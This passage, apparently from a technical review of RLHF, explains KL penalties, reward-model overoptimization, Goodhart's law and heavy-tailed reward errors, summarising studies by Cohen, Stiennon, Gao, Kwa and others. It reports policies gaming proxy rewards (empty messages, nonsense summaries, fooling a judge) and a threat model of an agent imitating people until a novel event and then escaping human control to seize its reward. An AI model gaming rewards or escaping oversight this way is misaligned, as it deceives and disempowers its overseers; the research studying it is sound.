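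The experiment used a tiny network of about 100,000 parameters and 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. The 100 possible two-digit answers were few enough to calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one. Before reinforcement learning, the network gave the right answer 44 per cent of the time, and about 13 per cent of its accepted answers were wrong.

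In one version, each problem had a different wrong answer that the verifier would accept. Training without a penalty made these wrong answers much rarer and raised accuracy to 0.978. With β = 0.3, the penalty kept them at the same share of accepted answers as in the reference policy, and accuracy reached only 0.821.

Training removed exploits that the verifier was rewarding because all 64 problems shared the same network weights. Suppose the verifier accepts "07" as the answer to 3 × 4 and rejects it for every other problem. Each time the network answers another problem with "07", training lowers the probability of that answer, and the shared weights make "07" less likely for 3 × 4 as well. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the proportion of wrong answers no longer depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer.

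When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, none of them pushed its share down. At the learning rate used for the main results, wrong answers ended up at about their original share on average, though individual runs varied widely. At three times that rate, their share rose by 60 percentage points. A penalty strong enough to hold the policy to the reference mix would help in that case. Li and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty helps only if the reference policy's mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

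Part of the drop from 0.978 to 0.821 comes from answers that the verifier rejects rather than from exploits. At β = 0.3, the best policy raises the odds of an accepted answer over a rejected one by a factor of only about 28, so it still gives some rejected answers. The benefit of training without a penalty depended on small enough steps. At the two highest learning rates, even the wrong answers that only one problem accepted became more common. Li and colleagues planted the exploits themselves in a network that can only do multiplication, so the size of the effect in a real language model is unknown.

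If the pattern carries over to human raters, the penalty's effect depends on how widely an exploit works. A confident tone might win approval on almost any prompt, like the wrong answer that was accepted on every problem, and a penalty could help limit it. A trick that works only on one narrow topic might fade without a penalty but survive with one.

### A reference policy that imitates people

The calculations so far take the reference policy as given. Designers usually trust it because it learned from human writing, and they hope that a policy close to the reference will also be close to the people the reference imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this isn't guaranteed.

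KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, under which the direct distance between two points is never more than the distance by way of a third. In the two rounds of training above, steps of 0.41 and 0.36 nats produced a total drift of 1.58 nats. The total can even be infinite when both steps are small. Suppose people never do a certain thing, an imitator does it 1 per cent of the time, and training leaves the policy identical to the imitator. The KL divergence of people from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, and that of the trained policy from the imitator is zero. But the KL divergence of the trained policy from people is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what people never do.

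Language models learn to imitate people by predicting text, which reduces the KL divergence of the human distribution from the model's. This divergence is large if the model gives a low probability to something people do, but it barely changes if the model gives a small probability to something people never do. Reinforcement learning can then make that small probability large.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses *Solomonoff induction*. This imitator considers every computer program that might be generating people's actions. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as the actions come in. Now suppose something happens for the first time, and call this event E. The theorem says that some policy can then achieve nearly the highest possible reward while staying close to the imitator:

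$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{imitator}) < \Delta \log 2, \qquad \Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d$$

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. U is the reward, u is a number that tells a search when it has found a good enough policy, and d is a constant for the rest of the code. (The paper states the bound with a division by log 2, which is also correct but about twice as loose.)

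The proof modifies each program in the imitator's collection by adding an instruction to behave as before until E happens, then search for a policy with nearly the highest reward and follow it. The modified program is at most Δ bits longer, so it starts with at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. The two programs make identical predictions until E first happens, so no amount of earlier data about people changes their relative weights. Across the whole collection, the modified programs therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight when E happens. This means the imitator gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least 2^−Δ of the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, and the logarithm of the ratio between those two probabilities gives the bound.

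The people being imitated might never behave that way under any circumstances, but the imitator hasn't seen enough to rule it out. More data helps only by using up the simple events that could count as new, and this happens very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a particular time step is itself an event, and there is always a later step with a short description, such as step number 10^100. An agent could imitate people until then and save its whole KL budget for afterwards.

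This is worrying if the highest rewards are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider agents that could get the most reward by escaping human control and setting the reward themselves. They still prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, another common measure of the difference between policies. With a limit on total variation, only the actions that maximise reward become more likely, even if the reference policy perfectly copies trustworthy people. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

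No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and language models are not explicit Bayesian reasoners, so the proof doesn't apply directly to any real system. The theorem shows that a policy with high reward and low KL divergence exists, but not that training would find it. It also gives no figure for Δ. If the extra code took just 100 bytes, the bound would be about 555 nats. The penalty for that much divergence would very likely outweigh the reward for a chatbot that is penalised anew on every short response, but it would be small for an agent that incurs it once and collects rewards for years. Cohen and colleagues reply to the first objection that Solomonoff induction is an idealisation of very careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should make people wary as real systems improve.

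### A teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real model. They used Mixtral, an open-weight language model, to write conversations between a teacher and a student. A fixed copy of the model played the student, and they trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, using the original Mixtral as the reference policy. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave a reward from 0 for negative to 1 for positive. This reward was plausible because a good teacher might well have cheerful students. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

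The researchers first tried the usual KL penalty with a fixed coefficient, but couldn't find a value that worked. Once the policy discovered a good enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. So they built a hard KL budget into the network, of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They ran three experiments with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because its policy had learned to collect much less reward than the others.

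With a limit of 20 nats of KL divergence, the policy learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply from the student, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Because empty messages are short, many more of them fit into 256 tokens, and each one added another half point. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With a limit of 10 nats, it couldn't change the spacing or reliably get empty replies, but it still used most of its allowed divergence to move towards silence.

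Almost all the KL divergence came from the first few empty messages, which were unlikely under the reference policy. After several empty messages, a language model assigns high probability to another, so continuing added little. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without changing the KL budget, empty messages stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. The average KL divergence per token is therefore a poor guide to how strange a policy's behavior has become, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total.

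Some crude exploits incur only a small KL penalty, which complicates the lesson of the three responses. Random gibberish incurs a large penalty because every token is improbable under the reference model, but a simple repetitive pattern can add little once it has started. Silence was a crude exploit that no attentive rater would reward, and it fitted easily within KL budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

Cohen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to compare the conversations, and it rated teachers with larger budgets worse. It chose the untrained teacher over the one with a budget of 10 nats in 85 per cent of pairs, and over the one with 20 nats in 89 per cent. It chose the 10-nat teacher over the 20-nat one in 82 per cent.

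The policy was probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral. At 10 nats, the two distances would match only if the silent pattern appeared in about one in 22,000 real conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that many teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just said "I didn't want to bother you". This is a guess, since they had no real conversations to count, but it seems reasonable.

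The experiment shows that a small KL budget can push a good imitator into a simple habit that people rarely have, but this supports only part of the theory. The theorem also relies on reward-maximising behaviour being simple in general, because a short program can describe the search for it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested this step, and the model's silence in the experiment was simple for a more ordinary reason. The experiment also included no unprecedented event for the model to wait for.

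### A more cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose a cautious imitator as a different reference policy. It keeps a set of the most plausible programs that might explain people's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it, rather than averaging over all the possible programs. If three plausible programs give an action probabilities of 5 per cent, 1 per cent and zero, the imitator gives it zero, whereas the average might be 2 per cent. Where the programs disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a person for help.

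The guarantee holds if the true description of people's behaviour is in the set. The cautious imitator then never gives an action more probability than people do. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its KL divergence from people, so limiting the first also limits the second. It also follows that a policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can't do anything people would never do. Making the set large enough keeps the true description in it with probability as close to 1 as the designers like.

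Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation to the cautious imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the group might leave out an important possibility. The agent would also need people available to answer its questions. An earlier theorem shows that the sum over time of the cubed probability of asking is finite, so questions become rarer, though their total number could still grow without limit.

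Keeping the agent's behaviour close to people's also limits how much better than people it can become, a limit Cohen and colleagues accept. In the LessWrong forum thread *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a reader objected that the plan stops working as soon as someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. The reader argued that people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they wouldn't have tried some of the steps. Someone in the thread also suggested that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past examples of normal behaviour probably are too.

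The guarantee also covers only what people never do. Cohen and colleagues assume that designers can trust the people being imitated to avoid the particular outcome the designers fear. This is reasonable when the outcome is seizing control of a reward system, but not when it is misleading a reader. If people gave the misleading answer one time in ten, a cautious imitator that had learned their habits would assign it a probability close to 0.1, and a policy that always gave it would have a KL divergence from the imitator of only about 2.30 nats.

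## Measuring how quality rises and falls as the policy drifts

In theory, 2.30 nats of drift can be enough for a policy to mislead every reader, but researchers need experiments to find out how far a real policy can drift before quality falls. They train policies against one reward model to different distances from the reference policy and measure the quality of each policy's output. Quality usually rises at first, then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers call this second stage *overoptimization*.

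The results depend on who or what judges the quality. OpenAI's 2020 experiment used human judges, but most later ones have used a large reward model.

### Summaries from an over-trained policy

To train their raters more closely, Stiennon and colleagues did many comparisons themselves before writing the instructions, gave new raters paid practice with feedback, and dismissed the worst performers. Raters also had to write down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the Reddit post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. The 77 per cent agreement between raters and researchers was for summaries from the smaller starting model, which had learned to imitate human-written ones. Agreement was lower on harder comparisons, and even two researchers agreed only about 65 per cent of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy.

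To study overoptimization, the researchers trained policies against an early version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, using different penalty coefficients. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Three of the policies, with coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, ended at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, so halving the coefficient from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the drift fivefold.

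With light training, raters liked the summaries more. With further training, their preference fell well below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the model's scores became anti-correlated with the raters' preferences, so the summaries it scored higher tended to be the ones raters liked less.

The paper prints eight summaries from a policy that had drifted about 250 nats. For a post about a landlord who hadn't repaired a broken fridge, the policy wrote that the landlord "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". All eight summaries contain the phrase "negatively effecting", three question marks in a row, and the words "dumbass" and "pls". Six mention a compromise, although none of the matching human-written summaries does.

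Stiennon and colleagues describe these samples as low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but say they still give the rough gist of the post. That overstates the accuracy of some samples. In one human-written summary, a girlfriend is secretive about her own social media, but in the policy's summary of the same post, she snoops through someone else's things. Still, a reader can tell what most of the posts were about, which is impossible with the "These These These" output in the review classifier example.

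A drift of 250 nats is enormous for text of about 50 tokens. It comes to 5 nats per token, so training had made a typical token roughly 150 times more likely. The result was still recognisable English, which suggests that this reward model did penalise complete nonsense, at least in the region that training reached. The samples also aren't persuasive. Raters saw that they were bad and marked them down, so the error was in the reward model's scores.

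One of the reward model's known mistakes may explain the pleas for help. About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships, and people who write such posts often ask for advice. Stiennon and colleagues took human-written summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A later version of the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the pointless question about 66 per cent of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter one only about 25 per cent. Training against the smaller model could easily have exaggerated this bias into pleas such as "pls halp".

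The reward model was also less accurate on the output of an ordinary policy trained with the KL penalty. The larger reward model agreed with raters on 70 per cent of comparisons between summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter starting model, but on only 62 per cent for the trained policy of the same size. Part of this drop is probably because the comparisons were harder, since agreement between raters also fell, from 71 to 60 per cent.

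### Best-of-n sampling

Stiennon and colleagues also tested a method that needs no training of the policy. *Best-of-n sampling* draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimisation, and the usual formula for the resulting drift is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 1,000 this gives 6.91 − 0.999, or 5.91 nats.

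*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) contains a short derivation. Suppose no two responses have the same score and each one is individually rare. Give every response a rank u between 0 and 1, according to the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is then

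$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The reward model doesn't appear in this formula. Picking the best of 1,000 responses costs 5.91 nats whether the scores are accurate or worthless.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The policy can at most give the better answer every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long responses the formula is close to exact, because n draws are unlikely to include the same response twice.

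Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, but that reinforcement learning had drifted further from the reference policy. KL divergences in nats are therefore not directly comparable between the two methods. Best-of-n selects only from what the reference policy writes, so if quality falls as n grows, the cause must be text that the reference policy already produces.

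### A reward model in place of people

Measuring a whole curve takes many human comparisons, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. Smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90,000 of those labels. The researchers could then optimise against a proxy and get the gold score of every response without paying human raters.

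Two formulas fitted the gold scores well. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants that depend on the method and the proxy. The gain in gold score over the starting model is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{best-of-}n:\quad & R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)\\
\text{reinforcement learning:}\quad & R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)
\end{aligned}$$

Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. For example, if a reinforcement learning run peaked at 20 nats, by this formula the policy would be no better than the starting model at about 148 nats.

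Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, where it predicted the gold scores accurately. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small drifts, because its slope at zero is infinite.

One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the highest-scoring response was "A sponge". With n = 100, it was a sentence about a tornado being a swirling cloud of air. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. This proxy had only 12 million parameters, and scores on single questions vary a lot. But the tornado sentence is grammatical English that the reference policy wrote without any training against the proxy, so overoptimization can happen even when the policy still writes ordinary language.

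Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so quality held up for longer. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that don't train a separate reward model, including direct preference optimization. They trained models of three sizes on Reddit summaries, with seven penalty coefficients for each method. Policies with a large KL budget peaked after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The largest model showed little or no overoptimization under one of the three methods. GPT-4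 judged the summaries. The reinforcement learning formula fitted its judgements well, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, did about as well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

### Why gold scores fall

Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They take four versions of the law from Manheim and Garrabrant.

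In the *regressional* version, the proxy is true quality plus random noise, and choosing high scores partly means choosing lucky noise. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward brings this much real quality on average:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

When quality and noise have equal variance, each additional point of score brings half a point of quality on average. Quality then rises more slowly than the score but never falls, so this kind of noise can't produce the later decline in quality, though noise with heavier tails can behave differently. *Causal* Goodhart has a similar effect. It arises when a proxy rewards something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, such as the length of informative answers.

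Gao and colleagues blame the fall mainly on *extremal* Goodhart, in which a pattern that held in the reward model's training data breaks down outside it. A limit on drift is best suited to preventing this kind of failure, and fresh comparisons should also help with it. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers split training into k equal stages, collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model between stages, the final gold score should rise by b × d × log k. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances d add up from one stage to the next, and it must break down when the stages become very short.

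The last version, *adversarial* Goodhart, occurs when a policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### The penalty as early stopping

Only one set of these reinforcement learning runs used a KL penalty, to test its effect. In that set, the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters, and the penalty coefficient varied from run to run. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same whatever the coefficient. A larger penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference, but this was like stopping training early, because a run without a penalty had the same gold score when it had drifted that far.

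The penalised policies had higher proxy scores at the same KL divergence. In theory, the penalty should have this effect, since it rewards a policy for gaining as much score as possible per nat of divergence. But the gold score did not measurably improve, so the extra proxy reward seems to have been mostly error.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. Their comparison runs were also restrained, because PPO discourages the policy from moving far from its own recent versions, which slows its drift from the starting model. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and Gao and colleagues couldn't explain why. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance but may take more training steps to reach that distance. Gao and colleagues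 measured this directly and found no such reduction, though only in one setting.

Early stopping is still useful. Outside laboratory experiments, developers have no gold score with which to see when quality has peaked, and a penalty at least makes a run settle at some distance from the starting policy instead of drifting indefinitely. But if Gao and colleagues are right, the penalty controls how far a policy drifts and has little influence on whether it learns improvements or exploits along the way.

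*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes one of two later methods that also try to steer the policy. It keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, however far that takes the policy from the starting model. The method avoided overoptimization at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had already begun to get worse. The region where the reward model is reliable evidently differs from the region near the starting model.

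The other method, from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is based on the premise that exploits often occur at sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to the response makes the score collapse. It therefore penalises steepness, measured by the size of the gradient that training follows. In one run on school mathematics problems, with a small language model as the judge, the gradient grew just as the policy began to fool the judge and its true score collapsed. With the new penalty, the true score didn't collapse. In tests with human preference data, the method won more comparisons than a KL penalty, according to a GPT judge.

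The theory behind this method covers only sharp peaks in the reward, so it gives no reason to expect protection where the reward is wrong over a broad, flat region. Giving high reward to a confident manner, which wins approval in almost any wording, might well be that kind of error.

### How much drift a given amount of data can support

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best achievable gain in quality grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

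The formula comes from a simple selection problem. There is a large collection of possible responses, whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. Raters compare M pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of their quality or of the prompt to come. The policy must then pick a suitable response using only the results of those comparisons.

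The KL budget sets one limit on how well the policy can do. When n is large, the best of n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is on average about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, and selecting it uses about log n nats of KL. A budget of K nats therefore allows a gain of about σ√(2K). Aouad and colleagues prove that no other method gains more within the same budget. For any positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2, and the smallest value of that expression is σ√(2K).

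The data set another limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy knows nothing about the rest, so on average they are no better than the mean. At best it can find the highest-quality response among about 2pM draws. Together the two limits give

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to this upper limit. If the raters compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, the policy has a complete ranking of those responses. For large budgets, its gain is then at least about 1/√2 of the limit. The same bounds hold when raters' choices are noisy, but more comparisons are needed.

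The KL budget should grow in line with log(pM). With 300,000 comparisons, the data limit it to 13.3 nats if every response suits every prompt (p = 1), and to 8.7 nats if only one in a hundred suits a given prompt. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 2.3 nats in either case, and the ceiling on quality by 8 to 12 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues say that a budget growing faster than this risks overoptimization, but in their model the extra budget is useless but harmless. The policy in the theorem uses the best possible estimate of each response's quality, so a larger budget never makes its choices worse on average. Quality can fall only if the reward model has errors that the policy can exploit, and the selection problem has no such errors. The formula therefore gives the point where gains run out, which may not be where harm begins.

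The formula also shouldn't be applied literally to a training run. Nobody knows p for a real set of prompts. Stiennon and colleagues' final policies reached 14 and 18 nats after about 65,000 comparisons, while the formula gives a limit of 11.8 nats even with p = 1. Raters still preferred those policies' summaries to human-written ones. Some of the KL divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't affect the reward, so its nats aren't directly comparable with those in the selection problem.

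The experiments follow Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. The gold reward model is a Llama-family model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A fixed 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers paired these responses into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

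For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, and plain log M explained 99.0 per cent. The two are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range it is nearly a straight-line function of its own square root. Growth in proportion to √M explained only 80.3 per cent, and growth in proportion to M 57.1 per cent. With noise-free labels, the square root of log M did significantly better than plain log M for the two larger proxies. When the researchers added noise that flipped a third of the labels, plain log M did slightly better for the smallest proxy.

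The evidence is strong that quality improves very slowly with more comparisons, but weaker that it follows the exact formula. The gold scores for individual prompts weren't normally distributed, so the result may be more general than the model behind it, or the fit may be partly luck. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a second method that reweights the same 8,192 responses by the formula for the best penalised policy, rather than training any policies. They leave tests with human preferences and real policy training to future work.

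### What a gold reward model can't detect

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* sets aside deliberate manipulation by the policy and the difference between the labels and what people really want, including cases where a response only appears to be what the rater asked for. Both problems matter a great deal for persuasion. Gao and colleagues call the second omission the main limitation of their work.

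When the gold reward model stands in for the rater and its scores also count as true quality, the experiment cannot measure a gap between the rater's approval and true quality, because the two are the same by definition. Any fall in the gold score must come from the proxy's failure to predict the gold model.

A gold reward model also can't be persuaded the way a person can. A person reading an argument may come to believe something false, run out of time to check it, or trust a confident tone on an unfamiliar subject. The gold model has no beliefs about the subject for the argument to change, and it always gives the same text the same score. But it may well have learned from its human raters to give high scores to confident mistakes, in which case a policy that learns to make such mistakes will appear to improve in the experiment.

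The sponge riddle is a small example of this. With n = 30,000, the winning response was a sentence about how a pothole lets water in and causes damage. Its gold score was 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge". Most people would say "A sponge" is the right answer, but in the data the pothole response counts as a gain in quality.

A larger gold model doesn't remove the problem. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a gold model with 7 billion parameters and justifies it as a substitute for human labellers because it is much larger than the proxies. The size difference ensures that the proxies are imperfect copies of the gold model, but it doesn't affect whether the gold model shares people's weaknesses. Gao and colleagues raise a related concern that reward models may share many mistakes. Their gold model and proxies were all built on GPT-3, so a proxy might look more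 accurate when compared with the gold model than it would when compared with real people. Aouad and colleagues use two model families, which should reduce this problem.

Human raters don't fully solve it either. Stiennon and colleagues measured the raters' approval, which fell because the over-trained summaries were bad in ways that raters could see. If the policy had learned to fool the raters, their approval would have kept rising. Even a peak in approval may come too late as a warning. True quality is approval minus undeserved approval, so if undeserved approval is still growing when total approval peaks, quality is already falling.

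## What is proved when reward errors have heavy tails

In most of these experiments, quality fell only after the policy had drifted some way from the reference policy. However, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that keeping a policy close to the reference does not always make it safe. For some kinds of reward error, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while its responses are on average no better than the reference policy's.

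Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error:

$$r = q + \varepsilon$$

Here ε includes both the reward model's mistakes about raters and the raters' mistakes about quality. The results depend on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{at}\,P(r > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0$$

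A distribution of reward errors is light-tailed if the chance of an error larger than t falls at least as fast as some decaying exponential in t, as it does for a normal distribution. Otherwise, it is heavy-tailed. A power law such as t⁻³ is heavy-tailed, and so is e^(−√t), although its tail is thinner.

### The price of a rare extreme

Theorem 1 starts from any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean. It states that another distribution exists with a mean above any chosen number and a KL divergence from the first below any chosen positive number. The proof gives a recipe. Choose a high threshold t and a constant c, and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, without changing the relative odds on either side of the threshold. Every score above t is worth at least t, so the mean rises by about c or more. The cost is

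$$\mathrm{KL} \;\lesssim\; \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(r>t)} \;\le\; c\cdot\frac{-\log P(r>t)}{t}$$

The last fraction is roughly the KL divergence, in nats, needed for each extra point of average reward. For a heavy tail, it goes to zero as t grows.

Suppose a response from the reference model has a t⁻³ chance of scoring above t, for any t above 1. The mean score is then 1.5, and one response in a billion scores above 1,000. Now suppose a new policy raises the chance of scoring above some chosen t to 10/t. With t = 1,000, that chance is 1 in 100, and the average reward rises by about 15 points because scores above 1,000 average 1,500. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the chance is 1 in 100,000, and the average reward rises by the same 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats.

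The table gives the KL divergence of the same recipe for other tails, where the gain is 10 or 11 points.

| Chance of scoring above t | Nats at t = 1,000 | Nats at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| t⁻³ | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| e^(−√t) | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| e^(−t) | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Standard normal | about 5,000 | about 5,000,000 |

With an exponential tail, the recipe requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however large t is. Gaining 10 points from that distribution takes at least 7.6 nats by any method, and from a standard normal distribution it takes at least 50.

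Theorem 2 shows that for any light-tailed reward, a limit on KL divergence also limits the mean reward, and any gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. This follows from the formula for the best penalised policy, which implies that no policy's mean reward minus its penalty can exceed β log Z, where Z is the average of e^(r/β) under the reference policy. Z is finite for large enough β if the tail is light, but infinite for every β if the tail is heavy. With a heavy tail, therefore, for any policy there is another with a higher penalised reward.

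### From scores to responses

Theorem 3 connects distributions over scores to language models, which choose tokens. Multiplying the probability of every response that scores above t by one factor, and that of every other response by another, preserves the relative odds of responses on the same side of the threshold. The KL divergence between the distributions of responses is therefore the same as between the distributions of scores. Any distribution over responses can be written as a series of next-token probabilities, so some policy produces it. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text and that each chosen token has a fully predictable effect. These assumptions fit a chatbot writing a single answer better than an agent whose tools or users may respond unpredictably.

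Corollary 1 combines the three theorems. If true quality is light-tailed but errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, there are policies whose KL divergence approaches zero while their proxy reward grows without limit. By Theorem 2, their average quality approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. None of these results requires quality and error to be independent.

The result is milder than the name Kwa and colleagues give it, "catastrophic Goodhart". In the example with a threshold of 1,000, training achieves nothing useful, but 99 responses in 100 are still ordinary. How much harm the policy does depends on the remaining 1 per cent, which could be harmless nonsense or something much worse.

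### When light tails are enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove a favourable result, Theorem 4, and this one does need independence. If quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the average quality of the best penalised policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. In the formula for the best policy, the factor e^(r/β) splits in two:

$$e^{r/\beta} = e^{q/\beta}\; e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$$

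When q and ε are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of quality. At a given β, the policy's responses are as good as if the reward had no errors, though the errors do use up some KL divergence. (For a best policy to exist at every β, the tails have to fall faster than any exponential, as normal tails do.)

Theorems 5 and 6 replace the KL penalty with a simpler form of optimisation, which keeps only the responses scoring above t and picks one of them at random. Both theorems assume that error and quality are independent. In Theorem 5, the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. The sum of two independent subexponential errors exceeds a very large number about twice as often as a single error does, because one of the two usually accounts for almost the whole sum. If the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, average quality returns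 to its starting value as t tends to infinity, because a very high score then almost always comes from a very large error and is little evidence of quality. For example, if quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a t⁻³ tail, responses scoring above 1,000 are only about 0.003 points better than average.

Theorem 6 shows that if the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected responses grows without limit as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Corollary 1 and Theorem 5 establish only the weak form.

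Kwa and colleagues checked the pattern by simulating best-of-n with n up to 65,536. With normally distributed errors, quality kept rising. With heavy-tailed lognormal or Student's t errors, quality rose and then declined. In five of six combinations, the decline began after n reached about 100 or 1,000. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, quality never rose much above its starting point.

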